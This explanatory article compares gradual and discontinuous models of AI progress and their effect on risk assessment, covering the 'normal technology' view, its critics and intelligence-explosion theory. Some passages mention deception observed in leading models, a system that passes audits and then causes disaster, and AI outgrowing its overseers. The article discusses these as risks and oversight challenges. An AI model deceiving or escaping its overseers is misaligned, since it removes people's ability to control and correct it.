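# Gradual or Sudden AI Development: How the Assumption Shapes Risk Assessment

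## What gradual, accelerating and discontinuous development mean

AI risk assessment means judging which harms artificial intelligence could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what people could do about them. It requires assumptions about how the technology will develop, because legislators and engineers would have time to learn from small accidents if a danger built over thirty years, but not if it arrived within a month.

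Researchers hold three broad views of how AI will develop. The gradual view is that AI's effects will unfold about as fast as those of earlier major technologies, even if capabilities improve quickly. The fast continuous view is that progress will speed up greatly but pass through intermediate stages that people can observe. The discontinuity view is that AI will at some point leap far above earlier trends, too quickly for anyone to react.

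Many people call the gradual view "linear", though few of its supporters mean a literal straight line. They mean that change, or its effect on society, will be slow enough for institutions to keep up. The word can be confusing because linear growth has an exact meaning, and some of the best-known trends in AI do not fit it.

### Three growth curves

Suppose that some measure of AI performance stands at 100 and is rising by about 10 a year. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount each year, so A(t) = A₀ + ct, where A₀ is the starting level, c is the yearly gain and t is the time in years. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage each year, so A(t) = A₀(1 + g)^t, where g is 0.1 for 10 percent growth. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the level. In the simplest case, it rises in proportion, so a measure that grows at 10 percent a year when it stands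 at 100 grows at 20 percent a year when it stands at 200. This gives A(t) = A₀/(1 − t/T), which goes to infinity as t approaches a finite time T, in this example ten years.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 100 + 10t | 100 × 1.1^t | 100/(1 − t/10) |
| After 1 year | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| After 5 years | 150 | 161 | 200 |
| After 9 years | 190 | 236 | 1,000 |
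| After 9.9 years | 199 | 257 | 10,000 |

Nobody could tell these curves apart from a year or two of noisy data. By the ninth year they describe different worlds.

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats all three as cases of one equation, dA/dt = kA^p, in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. With p = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. With p = 1 a doubling of the level doubles the speed, which is exponential growth. With p above 1 a doubling of the level more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other researchers use for the returns to research, a different quantity.)

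The formula goes to infinity, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Something will stop the process first, as crowding stops the growth of an animal population, so the full curve will look like an S. A hyperbola could still describe the steep part well, and that part might cover an enormous range of capability in a short time.

Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord points out that this requires rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short. If every round takes at least a week, for example, capability stays finite at every date, but it can still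 outgrow any exponential as long as the gain per round keeps growing.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives log A(t) = log A₀ + t × log(1 + g), which is the equation of a line with slope log(1 + g). In the example, the base-10 logarithm starts at 2 and gains about 0.041 every year. On the same chart, linear growth gradually flattens and hyperbolic growth bends upward.

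So a "straight line" in AI may mean fast growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. Ten years at that rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

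### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is an advance well above the extrapolated trend, and its size is measured in years of earlier progress. This measure comes from *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts wrote for a survey of past technologies. The researchers fit a trend to the data before a suspected jump, calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new level, and subtract the time that passed.

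If a metric jumps from 100 to 200 after rising by 10 a year, the jump equals 100/10 = 10 years of progress. If it had been rising by 10 percent a year, the jump equals n years, where 1.1^n = 2, so n = ln 2/ln 1.1, or about 7.3. The time since the last reading before the jump is then subtracted, so if that reading was a year old, each figure falls by one year. In AI Impacts' worked example, a metric at 600 had been gaining two units a year and stood at 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. Elapsed time is subtracted so that a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once scores zero, since it has only caught up with its trend.

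AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classifies a jump as moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equals at least 100. It counts a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

Whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Somebody who already believes a trend is accelerating will therefore find fewer discontinuities in it.

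The measure also gives odd results in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sudden thousandfold leap equals three years of progress, well short of the ten-year threshold. Counting in years measures how wrong a forecaster would have been, but it is a poor guide to how hard it would be for society to cope with the leap.

### Speed, inputs and effects

Fast change and discontinuous change are easy to confuse for that reason. The hyperbola in the table climbs from 1,000 to 10,000 in under eleven months while staying on its trend. A metric that has risen by one unit a year and suddenly gains twenty has a discontinuity of about twenty years, though perhaps nobody outside the field will notice. The forum post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes a break with the earlier curve, the steepness of the curve, and the amount of clock time that passes. Clock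 time matters most for whether people can react, while a break matters more for whether one company or government can get so far ahead that no one else can stop it.

Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* records that people have also called continuous takeoff "slow", "soft" or "gradual", so "slow takeoff" in an old debate often refers to the view that development will be continuous but fast. "Continuous" is not meant in the mathematical sense, since a continuous function can describe even the most abrupt rise if one zooms in far enough.

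A jump in capability over time can also be gradual relative to inputs such as computing power, data and research effort. Suppose that research effort has grown tenfold every five years, and that each tenfold increase has raised capability by one step on some scale. Then AI systems begin to do the research, and effort grows tenfold in three months. Capability rises one step in three months instead of five years. This is a discontinuity of 4.75 years when capability is plotted against time, but capability plotted against effort continues on the same line as before.

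Google DeepMind's safety researchers build on this distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with inputs. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over time, and they see a significant chance of a large jump once AI can do machine-learning research at expert level. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are small, rare and confined to a narrow skill. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins a developer needs, until adequate protection becomes too expensive for anyone. The assumption is most useful to people who can see the inputs. A government that knows only about the released products may be surprised by a jump that the company's own staff could see coming from the trend.

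Growth in AI capability differs from growth in its effects on society. Extending a line on a chart is easier than answering the question in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "What height of the line corresponds to important real-world outcomes?"

Computing power in a data centre changes a hospital or an army only after it has been turned into AI capability and that capability has been put to use. Genewein and colleagues note that exponential growth in compute might produce exponential growth in capability, only linear growth if returns diminish strongly enough, or something in between. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, organisations and everyday use, then happens at its own pace. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base the gradual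 view largely on diffusion, so they can accept rapid progress in the laboratory.

AI's effects on society can also grow faster than its capabilities. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative figure, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At that rate, society would still change a great deal even if the most capable systems stopped improving.

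### Takeoff, explosion and singularity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most writers attribute takeoff to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord uses the latter term broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI helps write the code of its successors.

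An intelligence explosion is the stronger claim that this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software-driven explosion more exactly, as progress that keeps accelerating by itself while the amount of computing power and human labour stays fixed. This definition does not require a break in the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the last, though the difference might not matter to people living through it.

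In mathematics, a singularity is the point at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity. In the AI debate, it is a point beyond which earlier trends no longer predict development, usually because of an intelligence explosion. After several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of the AI singularity combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computations per dollar or economic output. Eden defines discontinuity as a turning point in history past which people cannot foresee events, much as an observer cannot see past the edge of a black hole, and superintelligence as minds so far beyond ours that measures like IQ lose their meaning.

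Someone can accept some parts of Eden's definition of the singularity and reject others. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence would be no more important than earlier leaps in complexity. People who hold the fast continuous view accept the same two parts, for quite different reasons. But Eden defines discontinuity more loosely than AI Impacts, which measures it in years. Eden's discontinuity may take a few hours or several decades, so a fast continuous takeoff could end in a singularity by Eden's definition without ever departing from its own trend line.

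### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment names a hazard and estimates its probability and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, similarly defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. That definition leaves out warning time, which for AI is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival at full strength. It also leaves out how people could respond in that time.

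Emergency planners count warning time when they score hazards. Wake County, North Carolina's hazard plan (2020) bases 10 percent of each hazard's score on warning time, 30 percent on probability, 30 percent on impact, 20 percent on the area affected and 10 percent on duration. The Sauk-Suiattle Indian Tribe's *2025 Hazards of Concern* (2025) gives earthquakes a 4 for warning time, the worst score, and drought a 1.

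Giving warning time a weight of one tenth may suit floods and storms, for which shelters and evacuation routes already exist. People have yet to invent many of the protective measures for AI, so a short warning also makes the harm more probable and more severe. Adding up separate scores for warning time, probability and severity leaves out this effect.

Of everything in a risk assessment, warning time depends most directly on the assumed curve. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears when the measure in the table reaches 200 and is at full strength at 1,000. The warning lasts 80 years on the linear curve, about 17 on the exponential curve and four on the hyperbolic curve. If the measure jumps from below 200 to above 1,000, there is no warning.

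The assumed pace of development also affects the other parts of the assessment. The probability of harm within ten years depends on whether the capability arrives by then, and the severity depends on how much protection people have built when it does. The list of hazards changes least, but their order changes because criminals can misuse AI at any pace of development, while a system could outgrow its overseers within weeks only if progress were very rapid.

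The essay *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if AI develops continuously, overseers can notice when some critical variable starts rising more steeply, and can slow down or halt development. They can also study weak, clumsy versions of a dangerous behaviour, such as deception, before a strong version exists. After a true discontinuity, it is usually too late to do either. The essay also warns that continuity does not by itself solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

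## The case for gradual development and the risks it puts first

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as a kind of new species that may soon surpass its makers.

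The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They think institutions and voters can strongly influence how AI turns out, so they recommend treating it as a normal technology as well as predicting that it will behave like one. This makes the view harder to test than a plain forecast, because if governments ignored the advice and the prediction failed, the argument might still have been right.

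### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three parts of AI progress that people often conflate. Invention is developing new methods, innovation is turning them into products, and diffusion comes after both. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

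In slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation and names at least one speed limit for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the tool helps people | The last steps to a working product, and poor reliability |
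| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on invention matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they say would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, but they do think the limit exists. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet the field neglected neural networks for decades and has spent most of the last ten years on a single design, the transformer. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more.

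At the product stage, the difficulty is turning a system that tests well into a product people can rely on. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

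Products also have to improve through use, which can be slow when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades, because each round could only be a little more ambitious than the last. Narayanan expects this kind of slow progress to become more common as AI exhausts what it can learn from the internet and has to learn by doing. If AI has to learn from drug trials or experiments with economic policy, society will limit how fast anyone can run them.

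Early adoption depends on people's habits and caution. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on statistical techniques that were already decades old. Adaptation takes longest, because many people have to change what they do at the same time. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

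A hypothetical example shows why these limits add up to decades. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, three more to become a dependable product, five to gain its first users and twenty to reshape the industry they work in, for a total of 30 years. If AI did the research instantly and halved the time needed to build the product, the total would still be 26.5 years. Only faster adoption and adaptation could bring it down to a few years.

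The case for gradual development does not require capabilities to rise slowly or in a straight line. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. Neither one weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change how inclined anyone is to accept their view.

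### Four risks, and resilience

If people cause or prevent most harm when they put AI to use, safety work should concentrate on that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment.

Some who expect gradual development think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build weapons, but they didn't race to build power stations, because local people felt the effects of accidents and turned against the industry in many places. Companies that make aircraft or self-driving cars have similar reasons to care about safety, since a crash can ruin them. Social media companies had weaker reasons, because much of the harm fell on other people.

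Arms races, in which competitors neglect safety to get ahead, will therefore differ from one industry to another, and Narayanan and Kapoor want each industry's regulators to deal with them. They see the contest between the United States and China as mostly a race to develop models, without a similar rush to use them carelessly. They agree that military AI is a concern but leave it out of the essay, which is a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to adopt new technology before their rivals do.

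On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably. A model drafting an email usually lacks the information to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, so rules strict enough to stop criminals would also block honest users. They would rather strengthen the defenses an attack has to get past. Against phishing, these include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, safer operating systems and staff training.

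Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the four risks, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argue that companies will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has worked reliably in less important jobs, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail those jobs. Researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They would control AI by auditing systems before use, monitoring them during use and giving them no more access than they need.

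This last argument depends more on gradual development than the other three do. Small jobs are a good test for large ones only if the system doing the large jobs is much like the one that passed. If capabilities jumped between the two systems, the first one's clean record would be weak evidence about the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor give priority to the risks of people using AI for their own ends. They mention terrorism, cyberwarfare and the undermining of democracy, but they stress ordinary business practices that increase inequality most. In the guide they add that such effects are hard to foresee. Many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, which has not happened. Few expected so many users to take up AI companions, or foresaw that chatbots could flatter users in ways that feed delusions, which some people call "AI psychosis".

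This is why Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Society can build it without knowing which harm will come next or who will cause it. Their main example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is the early internet. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. For years, automated tools have been better than any human at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

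Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They note that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer them to tight restrictions on AI models, which they think would backfire.

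### How the view has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their argument about diffusion and become more interested in recursive self-improvement. In their original essay, they rejected a fast takeoff but hardly discussed self-improvement. They explained in September 2025 that this was because they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway. However well a system redesigned itself, "external bottlenecks" such as regulation and the need for real-world experience would remain. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

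By July 2026, Narayanan had made the exception part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. In its founding announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. In their view, institutions such as courts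 and professions keep society stable in the meantime but need serious reform. They see alignment as one of many defences against AI's risks and write that resilience, which they consider the most neglected, "must become central".

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capabilities and effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. More surprisingly, so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities down. People in the opposite corner understand the bottlenecks but want to keep existing professions and rules as they are. STABL aims to take both seriously. For example, one reply to the prediction that AI will soon cure most diseases is that drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept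 this and then ask whether trials could safely be made faster.

That question complicates the original forecast that adaptation will take decades, which assumes institutions change at roughly their old speed. STABL hopes to help them change faster. If it succeeded, AI's effects would arrive sooner than the 2025 essay predicted, for reasons its authors would welcome.

### How fast people are adopting AI

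AI has spread extremely quickly, measured by number of users. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

Narayanan and Kapoor had responded to this kind of figure a year earlier, when their guide criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. They wrote that the chart ended before growth slowed, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. OpenAI's latest total is six times as high, so the slowdown did not last.

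Their main reply is stronger. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI changed how the service chose between models. Until then, fewer than 1 percent of users had used one on any given day. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel similarly finds people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

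Work hours are more informative than user counts. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use made up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI yields about a quarter more than an hour without it (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875).

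Official statistics still show no surge in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about safety, accepted their economic argument in 2026 because growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

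But modest productivity figures are not yet strong evidence for either view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI's effects, points out that field data on the labour market cover only two years of a process that took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades before it proved transformative. Proponents of the gradual view would expect small gains in 2026, but so would most people who expect an abrupt change later.

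Attackers have moved much faster than employers. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). AI probably played a part in many of the October breaches.

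These attacks do not contradict the argument about the economy. Six months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, so the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability. But the attacks do weaken the original thesis's claim that the long delay between development and effects gives society time to step in. A criminal can use a model on the day of its release, while a hospital needs a budget and trained staff before it can defend itself with the same model. Slow diffusion therefore adds to this kind of risk, because it mostly delays the defenders.

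The British agency's other findings fit the case for resilience. It judged that the attacks were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The gradual view gives little reason to expect institutions such as schools and hospitals to adopt good practice quickly, so enough of them may not do so in time.

### What the critics dispute

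The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI soon taking over AI research, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot between patients. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing a survey by the American Medical Association, reply that most of this use is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. In that survey, about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The 76 and 12 percent figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things, and neither measures how often a chatbot changed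 a treatment.

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption in three places: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are the most difficult case for the gradual view because they face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and have every reason to use them immediately. When a company uses AI to do AI research, the same people invent and adopt the technology, which removes most of the steps from invention to adaptation. Slow diffusion in hospitals is therefore almost no evidence of how capable AI could become inside an AI company.

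People also disagree about what happens after that. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, those who expect rapid diffusion argue that highly capable systems could adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. The AI Futures Project imagines superintelligent systems persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. In the 30-year example above, such abilities would shorten the last two stages, on which the whole forecast depends. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system. Their argument is persuasive for laws and clinical trials, but less so for fitting software to an office, which AI can already partly do.

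*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post, makes the more basic objection that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and tells us little about the technology itself. Electricity may be the wrong comparison, because earlier technologies helped people think, while AI can do some of the thinking. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, only better, and that if it will, no jobs will be left for people.

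Narayanan's favourite counterexample is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan cannot explain this by any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. One profession over ten years is weak evidence about all work, but it shows that AI being able to do the tasks does not necessarily mean that no jobs will be left.

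Critics have also attacked the dismissal of speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war differs from misalignment because further research is unlikely to show that the true risk of nuclear war is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. It also cites an early March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, which contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the new coronavirus's exponential curve, with "base-raters", who trusted that the world seldom changes quickly, even if they could not say what would stop the virus. The base-raters were wrong. One case cannot show that they usually are, but it does show that their approach can fail badly during exponential growth.

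Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the gradual view, made two testable predictions about capabilities. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may soon prove wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public, were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters and would catch up by mid-2027 on current trends. The same post cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most of its debates against humans. But this does not test the persuasion prediction, because changing your mind in a debate doesn't harm your interests.

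The philosopher Dan Williams shares much of the scepticism about superintelligence, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he writes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Even the best of them dispute only the speed and scale of AI development, not its direction. They might show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual. Sceptics must therefore allow that the other side could be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

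Williams also compares forecasting records. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 that has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor call its account of the technology "eerily accurate", but they say Kokotajlo conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. So this record supports the critics on capabilities, but it supports the gradual view on the gap between capabilities and their effects.

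### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept a new model as evidence either way, so their view has to be tested against AI's later effects on productivity and institutions. Suppose the share of work hours in which people use AI rises from 3.5 to 50 percent, and AI still raises output in each of those hours by a quarter. Productivity would rise by about 11.6 percentage points. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.6 points a year to productivity growth, which economists would struggle to separate from other influences. Over three years, it would add almost four points a year to the recent rate of 2.1 percent. A few years of such growth would refute the claim that economic effects take decades. It would also count against their view if hospitals and courts reorganized their work around a new capability within a year or two of its appearance.

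The claims about safety need different tests. Resilience would look inadequate if AI-assisted attacks regularly succeeded against organisations that already followed good security practice. The argument about misalignment would fail if a system passed its audits, worked reliably in minor jobs and then caused a disaster in a major one, though that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name recursive self-improvement as the exception to their view, and it could appear long before productivity statistics moved. STABL plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents could not in the first trials. Success alone would not refute the gradual view, because the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain. The evidence against it would become strong if AI systems also began to clear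 those bottlenecks, for example by cutting years from drug testing or reorganising a large company in months.

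## The case for a sudden jump and the risks it puts first

The discontinuity view starts from recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor allow as an exception. If it quickly led to superintelligence, the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide, because a superintelligence could act without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described an intelligence explosion three years before his famous paper on it. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed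 that all this would happen in 1978.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected a singularity once greater-than-human minds were driving progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one possible route to it. He also thought that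 computer networks might "wake up", people might become closely linked with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicts a singularity, in 2045, but his reasoning does not support a sudden jump, because he reaches that date by extending smooth exponential trends in information technology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) identified three schools that used the word "singularity". The "accelerating change" school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technology follows curves regular enough to forecast from. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive. Good's school, which includes Yudkowsky, focuses on the feedback loop in which minds improve minds.

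Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Good's idea into detailed arguments. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), and Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### When improvement sustains itself

Good's argument has roughly this form:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
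2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine will therefore design a better machine, which will design a better one still.
4. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 also needs a premise about how much each improvement helps with the next. Each machine could be better than the last, but by a smaller and smaller amount, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... keeps growing but never passes 1.

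*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this premise as the central question and compares repeated improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, including the first, and then the process stops. That is 10 improvements if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the process grows until there is nothing left to improve.

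In Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more. The neutron level doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold after 28 minutes, when Fermi shut the reactor down. He had that much time only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that same average, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second and risen just as far in 1.4 seconds.

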